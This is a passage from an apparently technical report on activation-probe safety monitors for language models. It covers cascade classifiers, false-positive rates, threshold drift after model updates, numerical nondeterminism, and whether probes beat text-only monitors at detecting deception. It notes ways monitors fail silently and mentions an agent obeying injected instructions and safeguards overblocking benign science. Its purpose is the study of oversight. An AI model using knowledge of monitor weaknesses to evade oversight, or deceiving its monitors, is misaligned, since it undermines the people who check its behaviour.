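A cascade also saves money. In an earlier Anthropic cascade, the first stage was a language model that cost about a third as much to run as the second stage, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. That cascade cost about 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the second stage on all traffic. A probe costs almost nothing to run, so a cascade that starts with a probe and passes on 5.5% of traffic costs only about 0.055 times as much. This is about an eighth of the earlier cascade's cost, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

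The probe's threshold must be low enough to pass on nearly every harmful exchange, because the second stage cannot catch any that the probe misses. The second stage then has to remove the resulting false alarms. In Anthropic's shadow deployment, the system flagged only about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe passed on.

Kramár and colleagues tested a different kind of cascade for Gemini, with two thresholds on the probe's score. The system accepts prompts below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a larger model. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, though with wide error bars. A harmless prompt that scores above the upper threshold becomes a false alarm without the larger model checking it. The 8% comes from an offline test, so the share of prompts sent to the larger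 model could differ on live traffic.

### Reducing alarms from single spikes

The Anthropic probe scores an exchange as the model writes it, and one high score can end the reply. During training, the 16-token average mentioned earlier guards against isolated spikes. In deployment, the probe uses an exponential moving average instead, which needs to store only one number between tokens:

$$m_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\, m_{t-1}$$

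Here $z_t$ is the newest token's score and $\alpha$ is its weight. If the average is −2 and a single token then scores 12, a weight of 2/17, the usual equivalent of a 16-token window, raises the average to −0.35. A weight of one half raises it to 5, which would trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0. Kramár and colleagues used a weight of one half for the linear probe that flagged many harmless long prompts.

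The second measure changes what the probe learns. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge every position in it. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless words and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for those opening words towards a probability of 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each position by the probe's own smoothed score $\bar z_t$:

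$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$, which controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, is set to 1. A harmless opening with low scores in a harmful exchange then gets almost no weight, so training barely penalizes the probe for scoring it low.

In a harmless exchange, the weights greatly increase the loss from a false peak. Suppose 999 positions score −4 and one scores 3. Under the standard loss for yes-or-no labels, the peak contributes 3.05 and each other position contributes 0.018. The unweighted average is 0.021. With the weights, the peak gets 52% of the total weight and the loss is 1.60, about 75 times as high, so training pushes the probe much harder to remove the peak.

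Cunningham and colleagues tested both measures by setting each version of the probe to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The version with neither measure missed the most attacks, and the version with both missed the fewest. The improvement appeared as fewer misses because the flag rate was fixed. A developer using the measures could raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms instead.

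### What a flag rate of 0.05% bounds

Nobody labelled the 0.05% as right or wrong alarms. It is the share of all queries that the system flagged. Rearranging the earlier formula for the flag rate gives

$$f = \mathrm{FPR} + \pi\,(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})$$

If the system flags harmful exchanges at least as often as harmless ones, the last term cannot be negative, so its FPR is at most 0.05%. This bound requires no labels, but it doesn't limit precision, as the table shows for a million exchanges with 500 flags and an assumed TPR of 95%.

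| Harmful exchanges | Correct flags | False alarms | System FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 0.050% | 0% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 490.5 | 0.049% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 95 | 405 | 0.041% | 19% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 0.0025% | 95% |

Harmful exchanges make up at most 0.1% of traffic if the system catches half of them, and at most 0.5% if it catches a tenth, by the earlier bound of $f/\mathrm{TPR}$. The paper's tests with paid attackers do not establish the TPR on live traffic, because ordinary misuse may look quite different from the attackers' attempts.

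The probe's own FPR is much higher than the system's. The probe flagged 5.5% of traffic, so if no more than 0.5% of exchanges were harmful, it flagged at least 5.0% of the harmless ones. Quoting the system's 0.05% as the probe's FPR would therefore understate it by a factor of about 100.

Anthropic's post announcing the system, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026), describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". The figure is a fair upper bound on that rate, but it would be an accurate estimate only if nearly all the flags were false alarms. The paper describes no review of the flagged exchanges, which would be needed to estimate precision.

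The period the figure covers is also unclear. The main text gives it for the month-long shadow deployment, but an appendix comparing it with earlier systems' figures says the rates come from the first week after deployment. The difference could matter because users whose requests are blocked may rephrase and resend them, adding flags that would not occur in a shadow deployment.

### Comparison with earlier systems and the calibration target

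Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of its first generation of classifiers. The earlier figure comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which tested text classifiers on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. It is the increase in refusals compared with the same model without classifiers, or about 19 extra refusals. With so few, the true increase could be between about 0.2% and 0.6%. Those classifiers also covered only chemical weapons. With a different set of rules, the same method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic, so the rate depends heavily on what the classifier is supposed to block.

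Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison shows a smaller improvement. The table below includes their version of the first-generation design, which used separate classifiers for prompts and replies, whereas the exchange classifier processes both together.

| System | Flag rate on live traffic | Computing cost (first generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| First-generation text classifiers | 0.073% | 100 |
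| Single exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Cascade with the probe | 0.050% | 3.5 |

By this measure the flag rate fell by about a third, and both systems in the middle rows flagged a smaller share of traffic than the probe system. The systems guarded different Claude models, so differences in traffic may explain some of the differences in flag rate. The probe's clearest advantage is that it uses less compute.

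The comparison is also a rare check of whether a calibration target holds on live traffic. The researchers set the first two systems, and the second stage of the text cascade when used alone, to flag 0.1% of WildChat. All three flagged less than that on live traffic, by factors of 1.4 to 2.8. In *Beyond AUROC*, by contrast, thresholds set on curated prompts produced too many false alarms on real ones. WildChat may have been a safer basis for setting thresholds here because it consists of real conversations, but the target and the live figures are both flag rates on unlabeled data, so they don't directly measure false alarms.

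The probe system's live flag rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% target in the probe analysis, is not evidence that the probe's threshold transferred well. That target applied to a probe on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and the paper gives no live flag rate for that probe alone.

### Averages and the users who get the false alarms

With thresholds set to the same 0.1% flag rate on WildChat, the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues mention this without giving a number, but the result shows that two detectors with the same average flag rate can affect scientists quite differently.

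Sharma and colleagues measured such a difference for their text classifiers. The false-positive rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions up to college level, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA, which are written for graduate students. Both are far above the 0.38% increase on general traffic. At a rate of 26%, someone who asks ten such questions has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. Exam questions differ from working chemists' requests, but the results suggest that more advanced users get far more false alarms.

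A small group can have a high flag rate even when the overall rate is low. If the overall rate is $f$ and a group sends a share $s$ of all exchanges, the group's own rate can be as high as $f/s$. With an overall rate of 0.05%, a group that sends 1% of exchanges could have a flag rate of 5%, and a group that sends 0.1% could have a rate of 50%. If graduate-level chemistry made up one exchange in 1,000 and the system flagged 26% of it, those flags would account for more than half of the 0.05%.

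Anthropic deliberately accepted such a burden with its later model, Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards redirect flagged requests to a less capable model. The posts about these safeguards describe the classifiers as smaller AI systems and don't say whether any of them reads activations, so their figures are evidence about false alarms in deployment but not about probes. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This rate can't be compared directly with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and 5% of sessions were flagged, the rate per request would be 0.25% if each flagged session had one flagged request, and 5% if every request in those sessions was flagged.

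Biologists had a much higher flag rate than that average. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would cause many false positives. In August 2026, it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules about harmless uses, which cut biology-related redirections by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic gives only this relative figure, so the remaining rate is unknown. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

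The safeguards also affected outside tests. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of tasks for AI agents, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 answered itself, 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to the weaker model, and 22.0% overall. These figures imply that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks.

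After researchers at Amazon found a way around the cyber safeguards, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives from the classifiers that restrict help with developing advanced AI models as Anthropic adapts them to new threats.

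What counts as a false positive for these safeguards depends on what they are meant to detect. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that it considers probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". Its cyber rules are not meant to block uses such as debugging, log analysis and security education, and it treats any blocks there as likely false positives. It also blocks a large fraction of "low-risk dual use" requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, although it expects to allow many of them. Blocking such a request is an error if the classifier is meant to detect harmful intent, but not if it is meant to detect anything the rules prohibit. Two developers with identical classifiers could therefore publish very different false positive rates, depending on which definition they use.

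### Other deployed probes

Anthropic appears to use a similar cascade for cyber misuse in its Opus 5 model. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, describes a probe that screens activations across all traffic and passes flagged conversations to a trained language-model classifier, but it gives no flag rate. According to an Anthropic help page, the safety checks on Opus 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories. A harmless user can therefore trigger an alarm with text that someone else wrote, and an agent that reads many web pages has many more chances to trigger a false alarm than a short chat does.

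Google's probes for Gemini are also in use, but the detailed error rates that Kramár and colleagues published come from offline tests.

The Japanese technology company Rakuten uses probes to find personal data in messages to its AI agents so that it can remove the data before further processing. Goodfire, which built the probes with Rakuten, describes them in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). The probes label each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. They read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs alongside the one answering the user.

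To protect users' privacy, the researchers trained the probes only on synthetic messages in English and Japanese, then tested them on real production text. Ordinary activation probes lost much more of their recall (TPR) than probes that read the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Rakuten deployed the sparse autoencoder probes. A small language model fine-tuned on the same task did as well or better, depending on how strictly the researchers counted a match, so the test shows that a probe can transfer from synthetic to real text but not that it is the most accurate option.

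Goodfire focuses on recall because missing personal data was the costlier error, and it reports no FPR. It does give an F1 score of 96% for its best probe, without specifying whether that came from synthetic or real text. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A score of 96% means that precision and recall are both at least about 92%, so at most 8% of the probe's detections in that test were wrong. An FPR can't be calculated from this score because the test counts whole items, such as a complete address, and there is no obvious way to count the items that a message does not contain.

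All of these deployed probes detect misuse or personal data. The accounts give neither a false-positive rate nor a flag rate for a deception probe in deployment. A flag rate would be easier to publish, because a developer could measure it without deciding which replies were lies. If lies are rare, the false-positive rate could not be much higher than the flag rate. Someone would still have to judge what the model believed to find out how many of the flagged replies were lies.

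## When a calibrated threshold stops holding

A threshold chosen from benign calibration cases keeps its false-positive rate only as long as new benign cases produce the same distribution of scores. That distribution can change when users bring new tasks, or when developers replace the model or change its serving settings.

### New tasks

In four settings, Gao fixed thresholds on one set of cases and measured error rates on another. Each setting had three monitors, which used activations, only the visible text, or both. The table gives results for the monitor that combined the two. A unit is the thing a single alarm applies to, such as a request or a task.

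| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Benign calibration units | AUROC | FPR and TPR at the 5% limit | FPR and TPR at the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | whether the request is high-stakes | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64.2% | 2.3%, 74.2% |
| Refusals | whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 71.9% | 9.1%, 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | whether an agent will obey an attacker | 100 | 0.799 | 0%, 2.6% | 20.0%, 57.9% |
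| Web agent | whether the agent's task will fail | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

In the first two settings, the combined monitor stayed within the false-alarm limits but missed many real cases. With only 69 benign high-stakes units, the order-statistic rule had to use the highest score as the threshold for the 5% limit, which was stricter than necessary. Sample size therefore explains part of the gap between an AUROC of 0.957 and a TPR of 64.2%. It explains less in the refusal setting, which had 372 benign units. Dropping the safety margin there would have raised the activation probe's TPR at the 5% limit only from 71.9% to 74.8%.

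Activations still helped in both settings. At the 5% limit, the text monitor alone caught 37.8% of the high-stakes requests and 61.3% of the refusals. The text monitor also exceeded the 10% limit in the refusal setting, with an FPR of 11.8%, while the activation and combined monitors did not.

The web agent works in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records. Its test runs contained 2,237 scored steps but only 28 benign task templates. The calibration data had only the 23 templates mentioned earlier, too few to set any threshold. With no threshold, the monitor's measured FPR was zero, which Gao counts as a failure to find a threshold rather than a success.

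The largest overshoot was on AgentDojo, where all three monitors exceeded the 10% limit. In this test, a Qwen2.5-7B agent reads tool output containing an attacker's instruction, and the monitor predicts, before the agent's next step, whether the agent will carry it out. Gao ran the agent ten times on each case, with some randomness, and used different user tasks for calibration and testing. A case counts as a false alarm if any of its safe runs crosses the threshold, and as a detection if any of its unsafe runs does. Of the 82 test cases, 31 had both safe and unsafe runs and counted toward both the false-alarm and detection rates.

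For the 10% limit, the threshold was the fifth-highest of the 100 benign calibration scores, which should have kept the FPR below 8.9% with 95% confidence. On the new tasks, the activation probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and the text and combined monitors each did so in 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases were independent draws from one distribution, 14 or more false alarms would occur less than 0.2% of the time. The true probability is probably higher, because several cases can share a user task and so aren't independent. The text monitor also exceeded the limit, so the cause is more likely the change of tasks than something specific to activations.

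A second activation probe, which averaged over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% limit. The AUROC compares single attempts, whereas the threshold has to exceed the highest score among up to ten safe attempts in nearly every benign case. With only 38 positive cases, the true TPR could be as high as 9%.

The alarms were also spread very unevenly across kinds of task. At the 5% limit, every detection and both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks in the Slack messaging program. The text monitor's FPR was 14.3% on those tasks and 2.7% overall.

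The size of the overshoot depends on using ten attempts as the unit. When Gao recalibrated for fewer attempts, the combined monitor's FPR at the 10% limit was 11.8% with one attempt, 10.9% with three and 10.6% with five. The 20% figure therefore applies only to a system that retries tasks. These lower rates come from only 34 to 66 benign cases, so they don't show that a single-attempt monitor is safe.

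Gao lists further limits. The agent experiments used one agent model and one layer, and AgentDojo had one type of attack and four task suites. The protocol required 40 positive cases, but there were only 38. The four settings are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often thresholds fail in general. None of the four settings met all of Gao's conditions for a valid alarm policy.

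### A new model version

A probe's weights are fitted to one model, and developers often replace or modify their models. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied them unchanged to updated versions. Each probe was meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data or requests that a model should refuse. The combinations of model, target, update, layer and training sample gave 2,520 comparisons.

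Some of the updates quantised the model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of the 840 quantisation comparisons. Drops that large were far more common after fine-tuning. They occurred in 43% of comparisons with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and 54% with QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantised model. Across all updates, they were most common in probes for personal data (57% of comparisons) and least common in refusal probes (8%).

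The updated model's activations usually still contained the information the probe needed. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. A developer can also repair the old probe without labels by running the same prompts through both models, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the mapped activations. In a targeted test of 216 comparisons, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them.

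Duan reports recall at an FPR of 1%, but not the FPR that the old threshold would produce on the updated model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured that rate. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign ones. They then replaced the model without changing the probe or threshold. The study covers 16 updates between public models, and two of the updates were also tested on a second dataset, giving 18 results.

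The table shows eight of these. The FPR ratio is the rate after the update divided by the rate before it.

| Update | FPR ratio | TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
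| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both instruct | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last post-training step | 1.1 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruct model has also been trained to follow instructions. In the first row, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is higher than 15 because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts.) In a service with a million exchanges a day, that would raise daily false alarms from about 10,000 to 151,000. AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change from any update in the study. All 18 probes were still working by Duan's criteria.

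The result in the last row is more dangerous because nobody would complain about it. False alarms almost disappeared, but the probe missed nearly two thirds of the harmful prompts instead of about a quarter. A developer who tracked only the alarm rate might think the probe had improved.

False alarms can also increase much more on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones than on ordinary prompts. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's FPR on ordinary benign prompts was 1.2 times as high, but it flagged 2.2 times as many of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test set that includes these harmful-looking requests. Recalibrating on ordinary prompts would barely change the threshold, so the extra false alarms on XSTest would remain.

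### Why the two groups of updates can't be compared

Shire and Kim ran the study in two phases. In the first, which covered the change from a base model to an instruct model, the FPR at least doubled in eight of nine results. In the second, which covered later updates, it at least doubled in two of nine and fell by more than half in one. The phases differed in too many other ways to show that the type of update explains the gap.

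Every update in the first phase started from a base model, and the researchers gave both models the raw prompt. Almost every update in the second phase was between instruct models, which received prompts in the usual chat format, and the probe averaged over only the user's words. Most of the first phase also used a different dataset from the second. The researchers chose the second phase's updates using a rule they had fixed before scoring, but had no such rule for the first phase.

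The choice of tokens alone may greatly affect whether a threshold holds after a model update. When Shire and Kim read the last position of the formatted prompt instead of an average, the false positive rate after the update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell by at least half instead of doubling. They also selected a new layer for that version, so the reason for the reversal is unclear. Neither phase gives a failure rate that a developer could apply to another probe.

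The second phase is closer to what someone running a chat service would face. Across its four updates between released instruct models, the FPR fell sharply once and doubled once. After each of the four later post-training steps, such as the OLMo-2 step in the table, the FPR was 0.8 to 1.1 times its previous value.

In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned one Mistral model with LoRA on different datasets. After 25 training steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety data, the FPR at the worst layer was 21 times its target. After 25 steps on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, it was 1.6 times the target. Longer training did not make the damage worse. Each condition had only one training run, but the result suggests that brief fine-tuning on safety data can push a safety probe's FPR far above its target.

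### The two-moment model

An update tends to shift and stretch all of a probe's scores together, so its FPR can rise fifteenfold while its ranking of inputs stays the same. Suppose the benign scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the threshold for a 1% FPR is 2.33. If an update raises the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the old threshold is only (2.33 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.52 standard deviations above the new mean, and 6.4% of benign scores exceed it. If the harmful scores shift and stretch in the same way, AUROC doesn't change.

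The same update does more damage to a stricter threshold:

| FPR before the update | Mean rises by 0.5 | Standard deviation rises to 1.2 | Both | Increase from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 8.5% | 17.0% | 3.4 times |
| 1% | 3.4% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 6.4 times |
| 0.05% | 0.26% | 0.31% | 1.0% | 20 times |

An update can multiply the FPR most in monitors for rare cases, because they need a very low FPR to begin with. Consistent with this, the ratio for the Mistral update was 17.4 when the researchers set the threshold for a 1% FPR and 5.2 when they set it for 5%. They did not test rates below 1%, where real scores may depart from the normal curve.

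Shire and Kim's two-moment model applies this idea without assuming a normal distribution. It takes each benign prompt's old score $f$ and predicts its new score from the change in the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\tilde f = \mu_1 + (f-\mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

The subscript 0 means before the update and 1 means after it. The modelled FPR is the share of predicted scores at or above the threshold.

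Before they had any scores from the second phase, the researchers recorded predictions of how well this would work on that phase's nine updates, at seven layers each. The modelled change in the false positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90.5% of these 63 comparisons. A model that used only the shift in the mean was that close in 73.0%.

Most of those comparisons were easy because the FPR had hardly changed. In the 22 where it had changed, the two-moment model was within the same factor 77% of the time, compared with 41% for the shift in the mean alone, so the change in spread clearly matters. However, the model takes the new mean and standard deviation from the same prompts whose FPR it reproduces, so it explains a change that has already happened and does not forecast one.

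### Checking and re-setting the threshold

The same two numbers give a check that needs no new labels. The developer keeps the benign prompts that set the original threshold $T$, runs them through the updated model, and computes the mean and standard deviation of their new scores. With $\bar\Phi(z)$ for the share of a normal distribution above $z$, the estimated FPR ratio is

$$G=\frac{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}$$

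In the worked example, $G$ is 6.4% divided by 1%, or 6.4. The check raises a warning when $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Shire and Kim tested it on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first phase, and measured the true FPR on other benign prompts. The table compares the check with three alternatives.

| Check | Warns when the FPR has doubled or halved | Stays silent otherwise |
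|---|---|---|
| Estimated ratio $G$ | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Drop in AUROC, by Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |

Counting how many stored prompts now cross the threshold is simpler than using the formula and works about as well, except when the FPR limit is very low. With 1,000 stored prompts and an FPR of 0.05%, the developer would expect an average of 0.5 false alarms before the update, which is too few to reveal a doubling of the FPR. The formula would still give an estimate, but the estimate would be accurate only if scores follow a normal curve far into the tail. Storing more prompts is a safer way to handle stricter limits.

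When the false positive rate (FPR) has moved, the developer can reset the threshold from the same scores without changing the probe. The new threshold is the score that 1% of the stored benign prompts reach on the updated model. In all nine results from the first phase, this brought the average FPR back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting the threshold took one pass of 1,000 prompts through the model.

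Re-setting the threshold does not restore the old TPR. The probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the Mistral update and 35.1% after it with the new threshold. The TPR was 79.1% after the update but before the threshold was re-set, because the old threshold was then far too low.

The re-set threshold also meets its target FPR only on average, like any threshold set to match the measured rate. The order-statistic rule would use about the fifth-highest of 1,000 new scores instead of the tenth-highest, which would keep the FPR below 1% with 95% confidence. Both methods need stored prompts that still resemble the traffic. Shire and Kim cite concurrent work in which the FPR missed its target when benign prompts came from a different population.

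The repair that worked so well in Duan's study, mapping the new activations back to the old ones, is less reliable at keeping the FPR on target. Shire and Kim fitted such maps by two methods and kept the old threshold. With ridge regression, the FPR missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine first-phase results, all nine second-phase results and all nine LoRA runs. With a method that only rotates the activations, it missed by that much in six, four and three of the nine, respectively. AUROC stayed good throughout. Duan judged repairs by AUROC, so a developer who adopts this one still has to measure the FPR afterwards.

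These results come from probes for harmful prompts in open models with at most 9 billion parameters, and they may not hold for deception probes. Resetting a deception probe's threshold would also require stored replies known to be honest, and a new model might not give the same replies.

### A changed serving setup

Activations can differ slightly between runs of the same model on the same prompt. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each sum rounds back down, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. The amount of rounding also depends on the number format. The 16-bit format float16 rounds more coarsely than the 32-bit float32, and bfloat16, also 16-bit, rounds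 more coarsely still.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested whether these differences affect probes. The study used 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, with batches of 4, 8 and 16 requests and all three formats. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. To see how often individual verdicts changed, Khatri compared each probe's verdicts on the same example in two runs.

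Probes that read the end of the prompt were almost unaffected, and only 0.076% of their verdicts flipped. Probes that read the model's own output were less stable:

| Position of the token read | All verdicts that flip | When the tokens match | When the tokens diverge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

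The instability comes almost entirely from changes in the generated text. The model in these tests always picks the most probable next token, so when two candidates are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one it picks, and the two runs then continue with different words. In bfloat16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1% of cases, and by the 20th token the runs differed in 25%. In float32, changing the batch size altered no tokens or verdicts.

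A monitor's verdict can flip without the monitor making an error. In Khatri's tasks, one of the two verdicts must be wrong because the correct answer depends only on the prompt. But if a probe checks replies for dangerous content, both verdicts may be right because the replies differ. Many chat services also choose tokens partly at random, which makes replies vary far more than rounding does.

About as many verdicts flipped from negative to positive as the reverse (6,671 and 6,813 at the 20th token). AUROC moved by at most 0.05 percentage points, and the TPR at an FPR of 1% by at most 0.34. Changing the batch size is therefore no reason to reset the threshold, unlike the model updates, which pushed most benign scores in the same direction.

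Verdicts that flip between runs can still make individual alarms hard to reproduce. Suppose a monitor has a false-positive rate of 0.05%, and 0.05% of its verdicts on benign traffic flip between two runs. If equal numbers flip in each direction, the false-positive rate stays the same, but half of the false alarms in one run don't occur in the other. An auditor who reran a flagged conversation might find no alarm. Khatri expects safety probes at low false-positive rates to be more sensitive to this variation than the probes in the study, because more of their scores fall close to the threshold. The study's batches were also small compared with those in large services, and all of its flip rates come from the final layer.

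To avoid these flips, Khatri recommends either using software whose results don't depend on the batch or running the finished text through the model again in a fixed setup before the probe reads it. Rerunning the text works better for audits than for live blocking, which has to happen while the model is still writing. Probes that read only the user's request, like those tested on Gemini, have little need for either fix.

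One combination, Gemma-3-4B in float16, failed completely because the model's activations were too large for the format. At the three deeper layers tested, every value became "not a number", the code for an invalid result. Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, comparing such a value with a threshold returns "false". A monitor that doesn't check for invalid values would never raise an alarm, so it would show a false-positive rate of zero while detecting nothing.

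## Which validation results should count before a probe is used as a transparency signal

How good a probe's test results need to be depends on what someone wants to claim from its scores. Gao distinguishes three levels of claim, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

- Representation accessibility means that a probe can read the property from the activations. The evidence is a good ranking of held-out cases by a probe that the researchers froze during development.
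- Restricted predictive value means that activations improve on what a capable monitor can predict from the visible text at the same moment. This requires a comparison with such a monitor and an interval for the gain.
- Alarm-policy validity means that someone can rely on the alarms at a stated error rate. The developer must choose the alarm unit, lock the threshold on separate data, measure both error rates on new cases, include enough real cases, check for distribution shift and state what errors cost.

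In Gao's high-stakes setting, adding activations to the text monitor raised the true positive rate (TPR) at the 5% limit by 26 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 43). In the refusal setting, the gain was 11 points (8 to 14). Both results support a claim of restricted predictive value. On AgentDojo, the TPR fell by 3 points, with an interval from a fall of 8 to no change. For the web agent, AUROC rose by 0.02, with an interval that includes zero. The results in these last two settings support only a claim of accessibility, although the web agent's activation probe had an AUROC of 0.874.

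The refusal setting also shows why the same request should not appear in both training and test data. Of its 969 test requests, 207 are also in the training set. The gain from activations was 11 points on the full test set, but 8 points (5 to 12) on the 762 requests that were not in the training set.

A probe with a higher AUROC can still detect less and raise more false alarms at a given FPR limit. When Gao retrained the refusal probe to rank well only at FPRs below 10%, AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit the TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This is a counterexample to choosing probes by AUROC, but it doesn't establish that such retraining reliably improves them, because a similar attempt for the 5% limit failed and Gao had already seen the test results.

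### The information ceiling

A model computes its activations from text, so it isn't obvious that they can add anything to the text. Let $O$ be everything the model has read and written so far, $A=f_\theta(O)$ the activations that a model with weights $\theta$ computes from it, and $Y$ the property to predict. Anyone who knows $O$ and the model can work out $A$, which gives

$$I(Y;A\mid O)=0$$

The left side measures how much $A$ reveals about $Y$ to someone who already knows $O$. Gao calls this result the information ceiling. Any decision rule $h(A)$ on activations can be written as a rule $h(f_\theta(O))$ on the text, so a reader with unlimited skill and computing power would do at least as well with the text as with the activations.

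Readers and classifiers can miss information that follows from a text. Suppose a prompt asks for 347 × 812, and the model has worked out 281,764 before it replies. A classifier that counts words cannot find the product, but a probe might read it from the activations. A probe that beats a text classifier may therefore have saved the developer some computation without revealing anything that couldn't be worked out from the text.

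The ceiling also depends on the text reader seeing everything the model saw and knowing how this particular model behaves. In *Telling FIBS*, two models gave the same denial and only one was lying, so the transcript alone could not show which one. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, argues that giving a transcript monitor access to the model's internals can help only with claims that the transcript does not settle. A transcript settles whether the user asked about trademarks, but not what the model plans to do. Like the ceiling, this rule holds only if the reader draws every conclusion the transcript allows.

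### Comparisons with monitors that read only text

Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim proposed measuring the "black-to-white performance boost", which is how much a monitor improves when it can access a model's internals as well as its text. Goyal and colleagues summarise their finding as a weak advantage for deception probes over text-only detectors.

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* makes one such comparison, between a probe and GPT-4.1 Nano, which read either the model's reasoning alone or both its reasoning and its reply. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

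| Model | Probe | Reasoning only | Reasoning and reply | Probe agrees with reasoning-only monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9.8 ± 10.6 | 0 | 0 | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.4 ± 27.3 | 0 | 0 | 93.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.4 ± 18.4 | 68.5 ± 21.5 | 61.8 ± 20.9 | 93.8% |

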